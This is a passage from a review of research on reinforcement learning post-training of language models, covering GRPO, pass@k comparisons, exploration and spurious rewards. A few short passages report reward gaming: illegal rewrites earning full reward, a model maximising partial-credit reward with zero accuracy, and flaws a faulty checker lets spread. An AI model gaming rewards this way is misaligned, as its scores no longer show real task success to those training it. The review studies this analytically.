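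A rough calculation shows why the count is of groups rather than attempts. Each run has 102,400 attempts. The lock has changed in one problem in 20, and only half of those allow the six moves needed to win after two failures, so about one group in 40 can contain the relevant win. At the most common setting, the base model makes the switch about 4% of the time.

| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups that could contain the win | Expected successful groups | Runs that took off |
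|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 96 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 77 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 37 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

One win is enough to point a group's update towards the hammer, and further wins in the same group add little. Every row has about 100 winning switches, so their total alone would predict the same result each time, but with 256 attempts per group, those wins are concentrated in 10 groups.

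Repeating problems also creates new groups. When the 400 problems in the bottom row came up eight times each, all 10 runs took off. That test used eight times as many attempts, so it doesn't show that repetition is better than new problems. In a fairer comparison with the number of groups fixed, the count implied that about 6 of 10 runs would take off however often the problems repeated. Six took off when each problem came up once, 8 when each came up eight times, and 10 when each came up 32 or 64 times. The count is based on the base model, so it doesn't include the model's growing chance of success on a problem as it practises.

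The last test returned to the setting of one switch in 232 decisions, where no run had taken off. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs took off, and the fitted curve predicted 15.1. The 400 runs used to fit the curve seem to include these 20, so the prediction isn't quite a forecast. The result does show that the behaviour, which had looked impossible to discover, could be discovered with a larger budget. By the same estimate, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for a run to have an even chance of taking off.

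I find the comparison across training recipes more convincing than the close match. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the model size (from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters). In every case, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. A lower learning rate raised the number of groups needed two- or threefold, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The fitted curve couldn't predict the threshold for recipes outside the range it was fitted to, so other developers can't treat 35 as a constant.

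The experiments are also evidence against restarting a slow run. A single long run took off in 9 of 10 cases. When the researchers split the budget into eight runs that each began from the base model, at least one took off in only 3 of 10 cases.

### Learning to skip steps

The hammer did appear in the pre-training games, though rarely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) test whether reinforcement learning can build a procedure that never appeared in the pre-training data.

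The artificial world is a set of rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, "a" can expand to "qs", and "q" can then expand to "nd", which gives "nds". The reverse steps, called contractions, lead back to "a". A transformer learned from random chains of single expansions and contractions. In reinforcement learning, it had to contract a long string to the single letter it came from, using at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution made of single steps fits within the limit. At difficulties 2 to 5, the shortest such solution is one to four steps too long, so the model has to skip some steps.

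The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an illegal rewrite that happened to lead to the right letter would earn full reward.

Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved only 14 of 80 test problems (17.5%). It solved 10 of the 16 problems at difficulty 1 and none of the 32 at difficulties 4 and 5. The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO overtook it and was still improving at the end of training. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems, some of which the GRPO-trained model could solve within 16 attempts.

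Since the rules are known, a program could classify every step. Early successes consisted mostly of single contractions. After about 5,000 training iterations, "macro" contractions, which combine several steps, started to become more common. In the example above, a macro would turn "nds" directly into "a". Macros overtook single contractions after about 12,500 iterations, and the model increasingly reused macros it had found earlier. It also learned to make independent contractions in different parts of the string at once.

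Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts too, but most were illegal. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short derivation. Take a group of G rollouts, n of them successful. If some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO makes it more or less likely according to the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and an illegal rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The rewrite's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it reinforces the rewrite along with the rest of that solution.

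This is encouraging for outcome rewards, but it depends on illegal steps usually leading to wrong answers. If a flawed shortcut is more common among successes than failures, the same formula promotes it.

The pre-training data also mattered. In one comparison, two models saw about the same proportion of contractions, but only the one that saw more of them in unbroken sequences developed macros reliably. Practice at doing one reduction after another seems to have prepared it to combine them.

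The token limit complicates the claim that the result is new. It is what makes the problems hard, and the base model might have solved more of them if it could write for longer. The model gained a way of compressing steps it already knew, not new rules for rewriting strings.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time, using made-up names for the gates so that it couldn't draw on what it already knew about them. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved problems that required skipping steps, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every step in these solutions was valid. Training had never required a related simplification, but the model applied it on 7 of the 9 circuits where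 it would help. The model never used a simplification with a different structure, which would have helped on 11 circuits.

### Setting the starting probability in real models

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also controlled what the base model could do, but started from models that others had pre-trained. The task was to write a particular film quotation, and only an output containing the whole quotation earned a reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of each model towards the quotation and another away from it, and left a third unchanged.

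| Model | Chance of the quotation before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained towards it | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained towards it | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The copies trained away from the quotation stayed at 0%. Comparing paired rows for the same model is the most informative, because size and architecture are the same in both. Qwen3-8B, the largest model here, learned nothing when its starting chance was zero.

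Partial credit can help a model that rarely succeeds. When the reward rose as the output got closer to the quotation, the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10%. Clay and colleagues then tried one AIME problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved it 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10%. Also rewarding five intermediate steps, judged by another language model, raised it to 92%.

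They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, but their results support a weaker claim. The AIME model already succeeded about once in 25 attempts, and the copies that started at 0% never produced a correct answer under either reward. The researchers also wrote the five steps for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. Partial credit can raise reward without improving accuracy. On the AIME problem, the average reward of the copy trained away from the answer climbed to about 0.6, the most it could earn without answering correctly, while its accuracy stayed at zero.

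### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

An earlier controlled study, *Echo Chamber* (2025), pre-trained models on known mixtures of mathematical data and found that reinforcement learning amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reach a similar conclusion. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic in which one type of problem is easiest to solve forwards and another backwards. A model that had learned both approaches improved from 47% to 96% on harder problems, mainly by learning which approach suited which type. A model that had learned only the forward approach went from 57% to 58% and never developed the backward one. Reinforcement learning also failed to teach a model to chain several problems together unless the model had already seen short chains.

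Other experiments found combinations that seemed new. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Every puzzle that used the pattern A/B + C or an extension of it was removed from the training set, but the model learned to use the pattern anyway. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely applied them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget.

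In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used questions about invented people that required two skills: recalling memorised facts and using facts given in the prompt. When a model first learned each skill separately, reinforcement learning improved its results over its starting point, even at 512 attempts per question. When it first learned from examples of the combined task instead, the improvement disappeared by 32 attempts. A model with only one of the two skills gained little from reinforcement learning.

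An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests how to reconcile these results. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits until they were almost perfect at each, but never showed them a combination. None of the models solved a single test problem that combined the operations, even with 64 attempts. After the same reinforcement learning, two still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, but the test results alone did not distinguish it from the other two models.

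So a model can know all the parts and still fail to learn the combination, if it never puts them together successfully during training. A few examples can be enough to get it started. After 100 examples of combinations, one of the two failed models had 6% accuracy, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same pattern for chains of four string operations. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A warm-up on worked examples brought it to between 40% and 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%.

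Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, show that the choice of problems can determine whether such gains appear. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, which looks like pure sharpening. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems too. In a separate test, reinforcement learning failed in an unfamiliar setting when that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but 1% was enough.

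Reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that the base model fails in 1,024 attempts, by methods that the pre-training data never demonstrated, so the claim that it finds nothing new is too strong. But in all of these experiments the model already had most of the necessary skills, and it improved only if some rollouts succeeded. None of the experiments shows an outcome reward teaching a basic operation that the model completely lacked.

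### How far this carries over to large models

The need for successful groups follows from how GRPO works, so it should hold at any model size, though the threshold of 35 probably won't. The key-and-hammer models have at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and all their obstacles follow the same pattern. This may be why they learned the switch everywhere at once. A large model working on varied problems might learn a method in one subject but not in another.

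Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to move their game to OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The model won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions, so they couldn't run the training or test the count. The circuit and Countdown experiments are better evidence that discovery also happens in pre-trained models, but their tasks are still templates with rules that a program can check.

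Using the count on real problems would also be difficult. The researchers knew in advance that the hammer was the action to look for, and could calculate its probability even when it was far too rare to sample. A developer training a model to write proofs doesn't usually know which method is missing. The developer could count correct answers in a trial batch, but would miss anything too rare to appear in it.

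The count also depends on the reward being correct. In the key-and-hammer game, a rewarded switch is always a good decision, but a mistake that a faulty checker keeps accepting could quickly become common in the same way.

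## Released models compared with the models they were trained from

Developers of open models often publish a trained model together with the base model it started from. Researchers can give both the same problems, sample many answers from each and look for differences. This lets them study real mathematics, physics and programming problems instead of artificial worlds, but they don't control the base model's training data or how it was trained further.

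### Base models catch up after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the debate over these comparisons with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from Llama and Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

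They also followed one GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 barely fell. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

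On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base had missed but failed on four that the base had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, but doesn't add new reasoning. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned by imitating R1's solutions, solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts.

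A correct answer among hundreds of attempts may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four. Six problems are too few to be conclusive, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where it is hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

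### Does longer training change the result?

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), arguing that with enough training on unfamiliar tasks, reinforcement learning can find solutions that the base model lacks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles, and a second version for 3,000. To keep the model exploring, they periodically updated the reference copy in the KL penalty, so that the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its starting point.

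Four people who had worked on ProRL later helped test it with far more attempts. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled thousands of answers per question from the base model and from ProRL. On about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Every other trained model they tested also lost more questions than it gained.

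These totals make the result look more lopsided than it is, because the base model had solved three-quarters of the questions, leaving more for ProRL to lose than to gain. ProRL solved 5.7% of the questions that the base model had missed and failed 6.8% of those that the base model had solved.

The results also varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.

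The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that training with a teacher's guidance on problems near that edge raised both pass@1 and pass@256, so outside help may matter there.

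### When the crossing is real

A plot in which the base model's pass@k curve crosses the trained model's is weaker evidence than it looks, because the values for neighbouring k come from the same samples and so rise and fall together by chance. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, devised a test that accepts a crossing only if the data show both that the trained model is ahead at small k and that it is behind at large k. Yang applied the test to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. At the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one model passed, narrowly, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. The base model may still overtake in the cases that failed, but the data can't establish it.

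The token limit distorts the comparison because answers it cuts off count as wrong, and base models tend to give rambling answers. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of one base model's answers but only 12% of those from its trained version, DeepScaleR. On the same problems, DeepScaleR never fell behind the base model at 8,000 tokens but clearly did at 32,000.

On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL both fell behind the base model they share at between 11 and about 60 attempts per problem. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. Chen Yang also trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. All four fell behind the base at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a copy trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base throughout.

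The loss comes from a few problems. On most hard problems, the trained models did better than the base model, often several times better. But on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, their success rate fell to zero. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On the problems they no longer solved, the trained models nearly always finished and gave the same wrong answer each time, often the base model's own most common error.

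One possible explanation is that training strengthened an approach that works on most problems but fails on these, like the flawed shortcut in the mathematical example. The test can't confirm this because it doesn't include the training runs that produced the public models.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

The token limit can create a gain as well as create or hide a loss. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) measured how much of each gain comes from finishing an answer within that limit. The study covers 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from "thinking" models, which already wrote long reasoning before this training. Each model and its base wrote eight answers per problem.

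An answer scores only if the model finishes it within the token limit and gets it right, so

accuracy = share finished × accuracy once finished

A change in accuracy then splits into two parts:

finishing = change in share finished × trained model's accuracy once finished

reliability = base model's share finished × change in accuracy once finished

*Reach* covers problems that the base finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. Shan Yang adds up the trained model's accuracy on these problems, subtracts the base's accuracy on problems that the trained model always finished but got wrong, and divides by the total number of problems. The subtraction corrects for luck, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. To avoid counting anything twice, Shan Yang calculates finishing and reliability without the problems the base never solved,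 and adds the subtracted amount back to reliability. Reach, finishing and reliability then add up to the whole change.

On 300 physics problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model JustRL-DeepSeek finished 98% of its answers, compared with 82% for its base model. Its accuracy was 9.2 points higher, and about two-thirds of that gain (6.3 points) came from finishing more answers within the limit. Reliability contributed another 3.2 points, and reach reduced the gain by 0.3.

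The table compares it with four other models on the same physics problems, each run at about the token limit used in its training. The last four columns are in percentage points, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Trained model | Token limit | Answers finished, base → trained | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
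| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

ProRL's reliability appears to fall because it now finishes harder problems, which lower its average. On problems both models finish, its reliability rose by 2.3 points.

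Across the study, finishing within the token limit accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. A model might fail to finish because it doesn't know how to solve the problem, so Shan Yang also tested the base models with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%.

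In 16 of the 20 cases, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the training limit. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while the share of answers finished barely changed. Reliability also rose in all 16 on the problems that both models finished, though in four cases the rise could be due to chance. Most of these models had trained almost entirely on mathematics, so the improvement carried over to another subject. Some of the improvement is an artefact of strict grading. Of 40 problems where the trained model was right more often, 12 showed a difference only in the form of the answer or in how the checker graded it.

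For 26 of the other 28 problems, a language model identified a decisive step in the trained model's correct solution. All 26 steps also appeared in the base model's attempts. In 17 cases, the base model's wrong solutions stated the step but failed to carry it through. At least on these problems, training made the model better at using steps it already wrote.

Reach was small everywhere. It added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of problems: the 300 physics problems, 671 harder ones, a standard mathematics benchmark and 276 recent competition problems. Shan Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, the study drew more samples:

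| What happened to the 121 cases | Number |
|---|---|
| The base solved the problem in 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The difference disappeared in new samples from both models | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model used physics the base got wrong | 3 |

Reading the other 23 cases without resampling them added two more real differences, bringing the total to 5 in 144 (3.5%). Two of the five came from ProRL v2, which is weak evidence in favour of long training.

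The definition of reach is strict because it excludes any problem on which the base left even one attempt unfinished. If such problems counted when the base never solved them, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points instead of about zero. The bases may also have had little left to gain, since distillation had already taught most of them a stronger model's methods. In the same paper, a small training run on another thinking model also improved results mainly because the model finished more attempts.

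QuestA and KnowRL had the greatest reach on the harder physics problems, at 1.8 and 1.5 points. Their developers had added partial solutions or hints to the training problems, a form of structured exploration. But both models trained on the same set of hard problems, so the choice of problems may explain their lead just as well as the hints.

### Which words carry the gain

If the base model already writes most of the necessary steps, a trained model may differ from it in relatively few choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by generating text with two models together. At each token, their program compared the most likely next token under Qwen3-4B-Base with the most likely one under a GRPO-trained version. If the two differed, it used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model.

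On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. The combination reached 18.4%, about 90% of the gain, with only 4% of its tokens coming from the trained model. The trained model still made about 240 changes per solution in 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Each change also affects all the text after it, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

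The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Three-quarters of the changes in the successful solutions were ordinary differences in wording, not the "Wait" that reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%, probably because the interruptions came whether or not there was anything to check.

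Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sharpening alone could produce the gain. They sampled from the base model in a way that strongly favours whole solutions with high probability. This recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on an easier benchmark and brought no consistent gain on AIME. So the trained model differs from its base in more than confidence, as it prefers different tokens at places that affect whether the solution succeeds.

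The combination also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base, though its lead over the base could be due to chance. It runs both models for every token, so the same number of attempts takes more computation. The result suggests that much of the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the trained model's loss of variety.

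### Narrowing at the opening

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the place in a solution where variety disappears. They used the number game Countdown because a program can list every valid solution. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Both of these solutions open with "4 ×", while others open with another number or operation.

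Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, raised its accuracy from 5.1% to 28.5% between steps 50 and 275. But the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%, and its pass@256 fell from 60% to 39%. A public GRPO run also gained accuracy but lost variety.

A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. To distinguish these causes, Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of a chosen solution, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. The step-275 model completed a solution with the chosen opening 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when given the opening. The step-50 model succeeded 11.3% of the time with the same help. The model had therefore become better at finishing these solutions, although it had almost stopped starting them.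 The step-275 model succeeded 53% of the time even when given 28 openings that it had never produced in 320 attempts.

A very small intervention at the right point can recover a lost method, which is encouraging for structured exploration. When Zhou and Li divided the attempts evenly among the workable openings, the step-275 model found 7.7 percentage points more of the valid solutions. Dividing them the same way made no clear difference at step 50, when the model still varied its openings on its own. Asking the later model for a different method added only 1.4 points. However, dividing the attempts required a solver to identify the workable openings in advance.

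Longer problems show some of the same pattern. In a word problem about baking cookies, a Qwen base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. The trained version never did so in 64 attempts and nearly always set up the same equation. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training reduced the entropy of the first calculation by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter one.

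A better opening isn't always enough for a trained model to solve a problem. Chen Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning on competition problems that the trained models could no longer solve at all, and they still failed on most of them. A model that strongly prefers the wrong approach has many more chances to return to it in a long proof or calculation than in a Countdown solution, which has only 6 to 10 tokens left after its opening.

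The narrowing also isn't inevitable. OLMo-3 is an open model trained in several stages before RLVR. Over those stages and RLVR, its accuracy rose from 45% to 61% and its pass@64 from 78% to 83%, while the entropy of its first calculation hardly fell. In Countdown, a model that learned from several worked solutions per problem found 71% of the valid solutions, compared with 27% for the GRPO model, though its accuracy was lower (33% compared with 43%).

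### Different runs improve the same problems

If the base model supplies the steps, it may also determine which problems training can improve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 models, each trained from one of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models, on hard problems that the base model solved at least once but no more than about 10% of the time.

Runs by different groups, with different algorithms, tended to improve on the same problems. Duan repeatedly split the runs from one base model into two halves, averaged each problem's gain within each half and measured how well the averages agreed. Duan estimated from this agreement that a perfect predictor of the average gains could reach a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation between the gains of the two base models was only 0.25, so a problem that training fixes for one may stay unsolved for the other.

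This agreement is clearest in averages over many runs. In a single run, the shared pattern explained only 28% of the variation between problems for one base model and 36% for the other. Sampling noise explained another 5% to 7%. The rest was particular to the run, so the training method or luck could still have a large effect.

The base model's success rate on a problem correlated only weakly with the gain on that problem after training (0.19 and 0.29). A single earlier run by another group predicted a new run better than any measurement Duan took from the base model. This weakens the case for training methods that choose problems by their current success rate, because a model can improve by very different amounts on two problems with the same rate.

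### What finished models can't show about cause

Even thousands of failed attempts can't show that a base model lacks a method. At the 95% confidence level, eight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, and 8,192 failures with a rate as high as about one in 2,700. But in a training run as long as R1-Zero's, a method that appears once in 100,000 solutions would appear about 50 times, often enough for training to strengthen it.

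For the same reason, training isn't trivial just because the base model's samples include a solution. In the key-and-hammer game, the model sometimes switched tools before training, but only some training runs made it do so reliably. Whether that counts as a "new" skill depends partly on the definition. For someone who can make only a few attempts, raising the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two would make a useless model useful.

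Comparing released models also can't isolate the effect of each part of a training recipe. ProRL differs from JustRL-DeepSeek in training length, training problems, token limit and use of a KL penalty, so the comparison can't show which of these produced ProRL's few new solutions. Groups probably release their more successful runs, so failed recipes would be missing from the comparison. The largest model in the twenty-model comparison has 32 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the leading models, whose developers rarely release the base models.

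Wu and colleagues removed some of these differences by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways on the same problems. At 256 attempts, reinforcement learning with DAPO lost more problems than it gained on four of six mathematics benchmarks, while imitating worked solutions caused no net loss on any. But the worked solutions gave the model examples it might never have written itself, so the difference may come from those examples rather than the reward. To test whether better exploration would have kept the lost solutions, researchers have to train the same model on the same problems with the same reward and change only how it explores.

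## Experiments with scarce, noisy and self-generated rewards

Before researchers change how a model explores, they need to know how well plain sampling works when the reward is weak. Rahman and colleagues tested this by keeping the training algorithm fixed and making the supervision worse. They gave models very few problems, then an answer key with errors, then no answer key.

They trained two families of models with GRPO. The Qwen2.5 models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the "Math" versions had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. The Llama 3 models have 3 and 8 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions, since the base Llama models didn't reliably put their answers in the required format. The problems covered mathematics, science and two graph puzzles of a kind rarely found in pre-training text. The Alignment Project,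 a research fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, supported one of the researchers, Pavel Izmailov, with a grant.

For each model, Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to every candidate problem and kept only the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. Every model could therefore already solve its training problems some of the time, so a complete lack of right answers does not explain the cases where training failed.

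### Learning from eight problems

In the test with the least data, a model trained on eight problems. The program repeated them to fill each batch, so the model wrote 64 solutions to every problem at every step. Rahman and colleagues recorded when the training reward stopped rising, a point they call *reward saturation*. They define it as the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run, ignoring the last 50 of the 496 steps.

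The table covers training on eight mathematics problems. Gains are measured in percentage points from the start of training to saturation. MATH-500 and AMC are mathematics benchmarks, and SCP-Hard is a set of science problems.

| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +18.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +12.7 | +7.0 |
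| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +3.9 |

Llama learned to solve its eight training problems much faster than either Qwen model but generalized much less. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it memorized the answers. More training didn't help, probably because GRPO gets no signal from a group of solutions that are all correct. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalize meaningfully, while Qwen's results on mathematics hardly depended on the number of problems.

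Late saturation is only a rough guide to success. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before the Math version but gained more on MATH-500 (an appendix to the paper lists an even larger gain of 42.6 points). The comparison between the Qwen and Llama families is also uneven because the Qwen models had no instruction training. Part of their gain may come from learning to present an answer properly, which Llama could already do.

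The subject of the eight problems mattered little. Eight science problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 25.3 points, nearly as much as eight mathematics problems did. Graph puzzles raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score by 21 points. Eight science problems can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the 25.3-point gain probably came from abilities the model already had. The pass@k results also support this explanation. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on mathematics, its average accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points, but its pass@16 rose by only 2.6.

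### Gains from meaningless rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this idea to its limit. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps with five different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
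| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin flip contains no information about mathematics. The effect was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models rewarded at random or for wrong answers usually stayed the same or got worse.

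Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code in its solutions but can't run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share of code solutions to about 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which accounts for about 8 of the 21 points gained with coin-flip rewards. Even writing code in every solution would have raised the score to only 60.9%, so something else must have improved too.

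Random rewards should strengthen a habit as often as they weaken it. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. If clipping stops a token's probability from changing by more than 20% of its value, it limits only the falls of a token at 90%, which can't rise that far without passing 100%. For a token at 1%, it limits both rises and falls. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely, and so do the habits they belong to. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that updates from random rewards under clipping mainly change the policy's entropy. Clipping can't explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, because they made only one update per batch, and clipping has no effect until an earlier update on the same batch has changed the probabilities.

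Other researchers suspect a problem with the benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to data contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the pre-training text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and argues that meaningless rewards switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, fit this explanation. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), object that papers including *Spurious Rewards* report lower starting scores than official or standardized evaluations of the same models, which would make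 the gains from training look larger.

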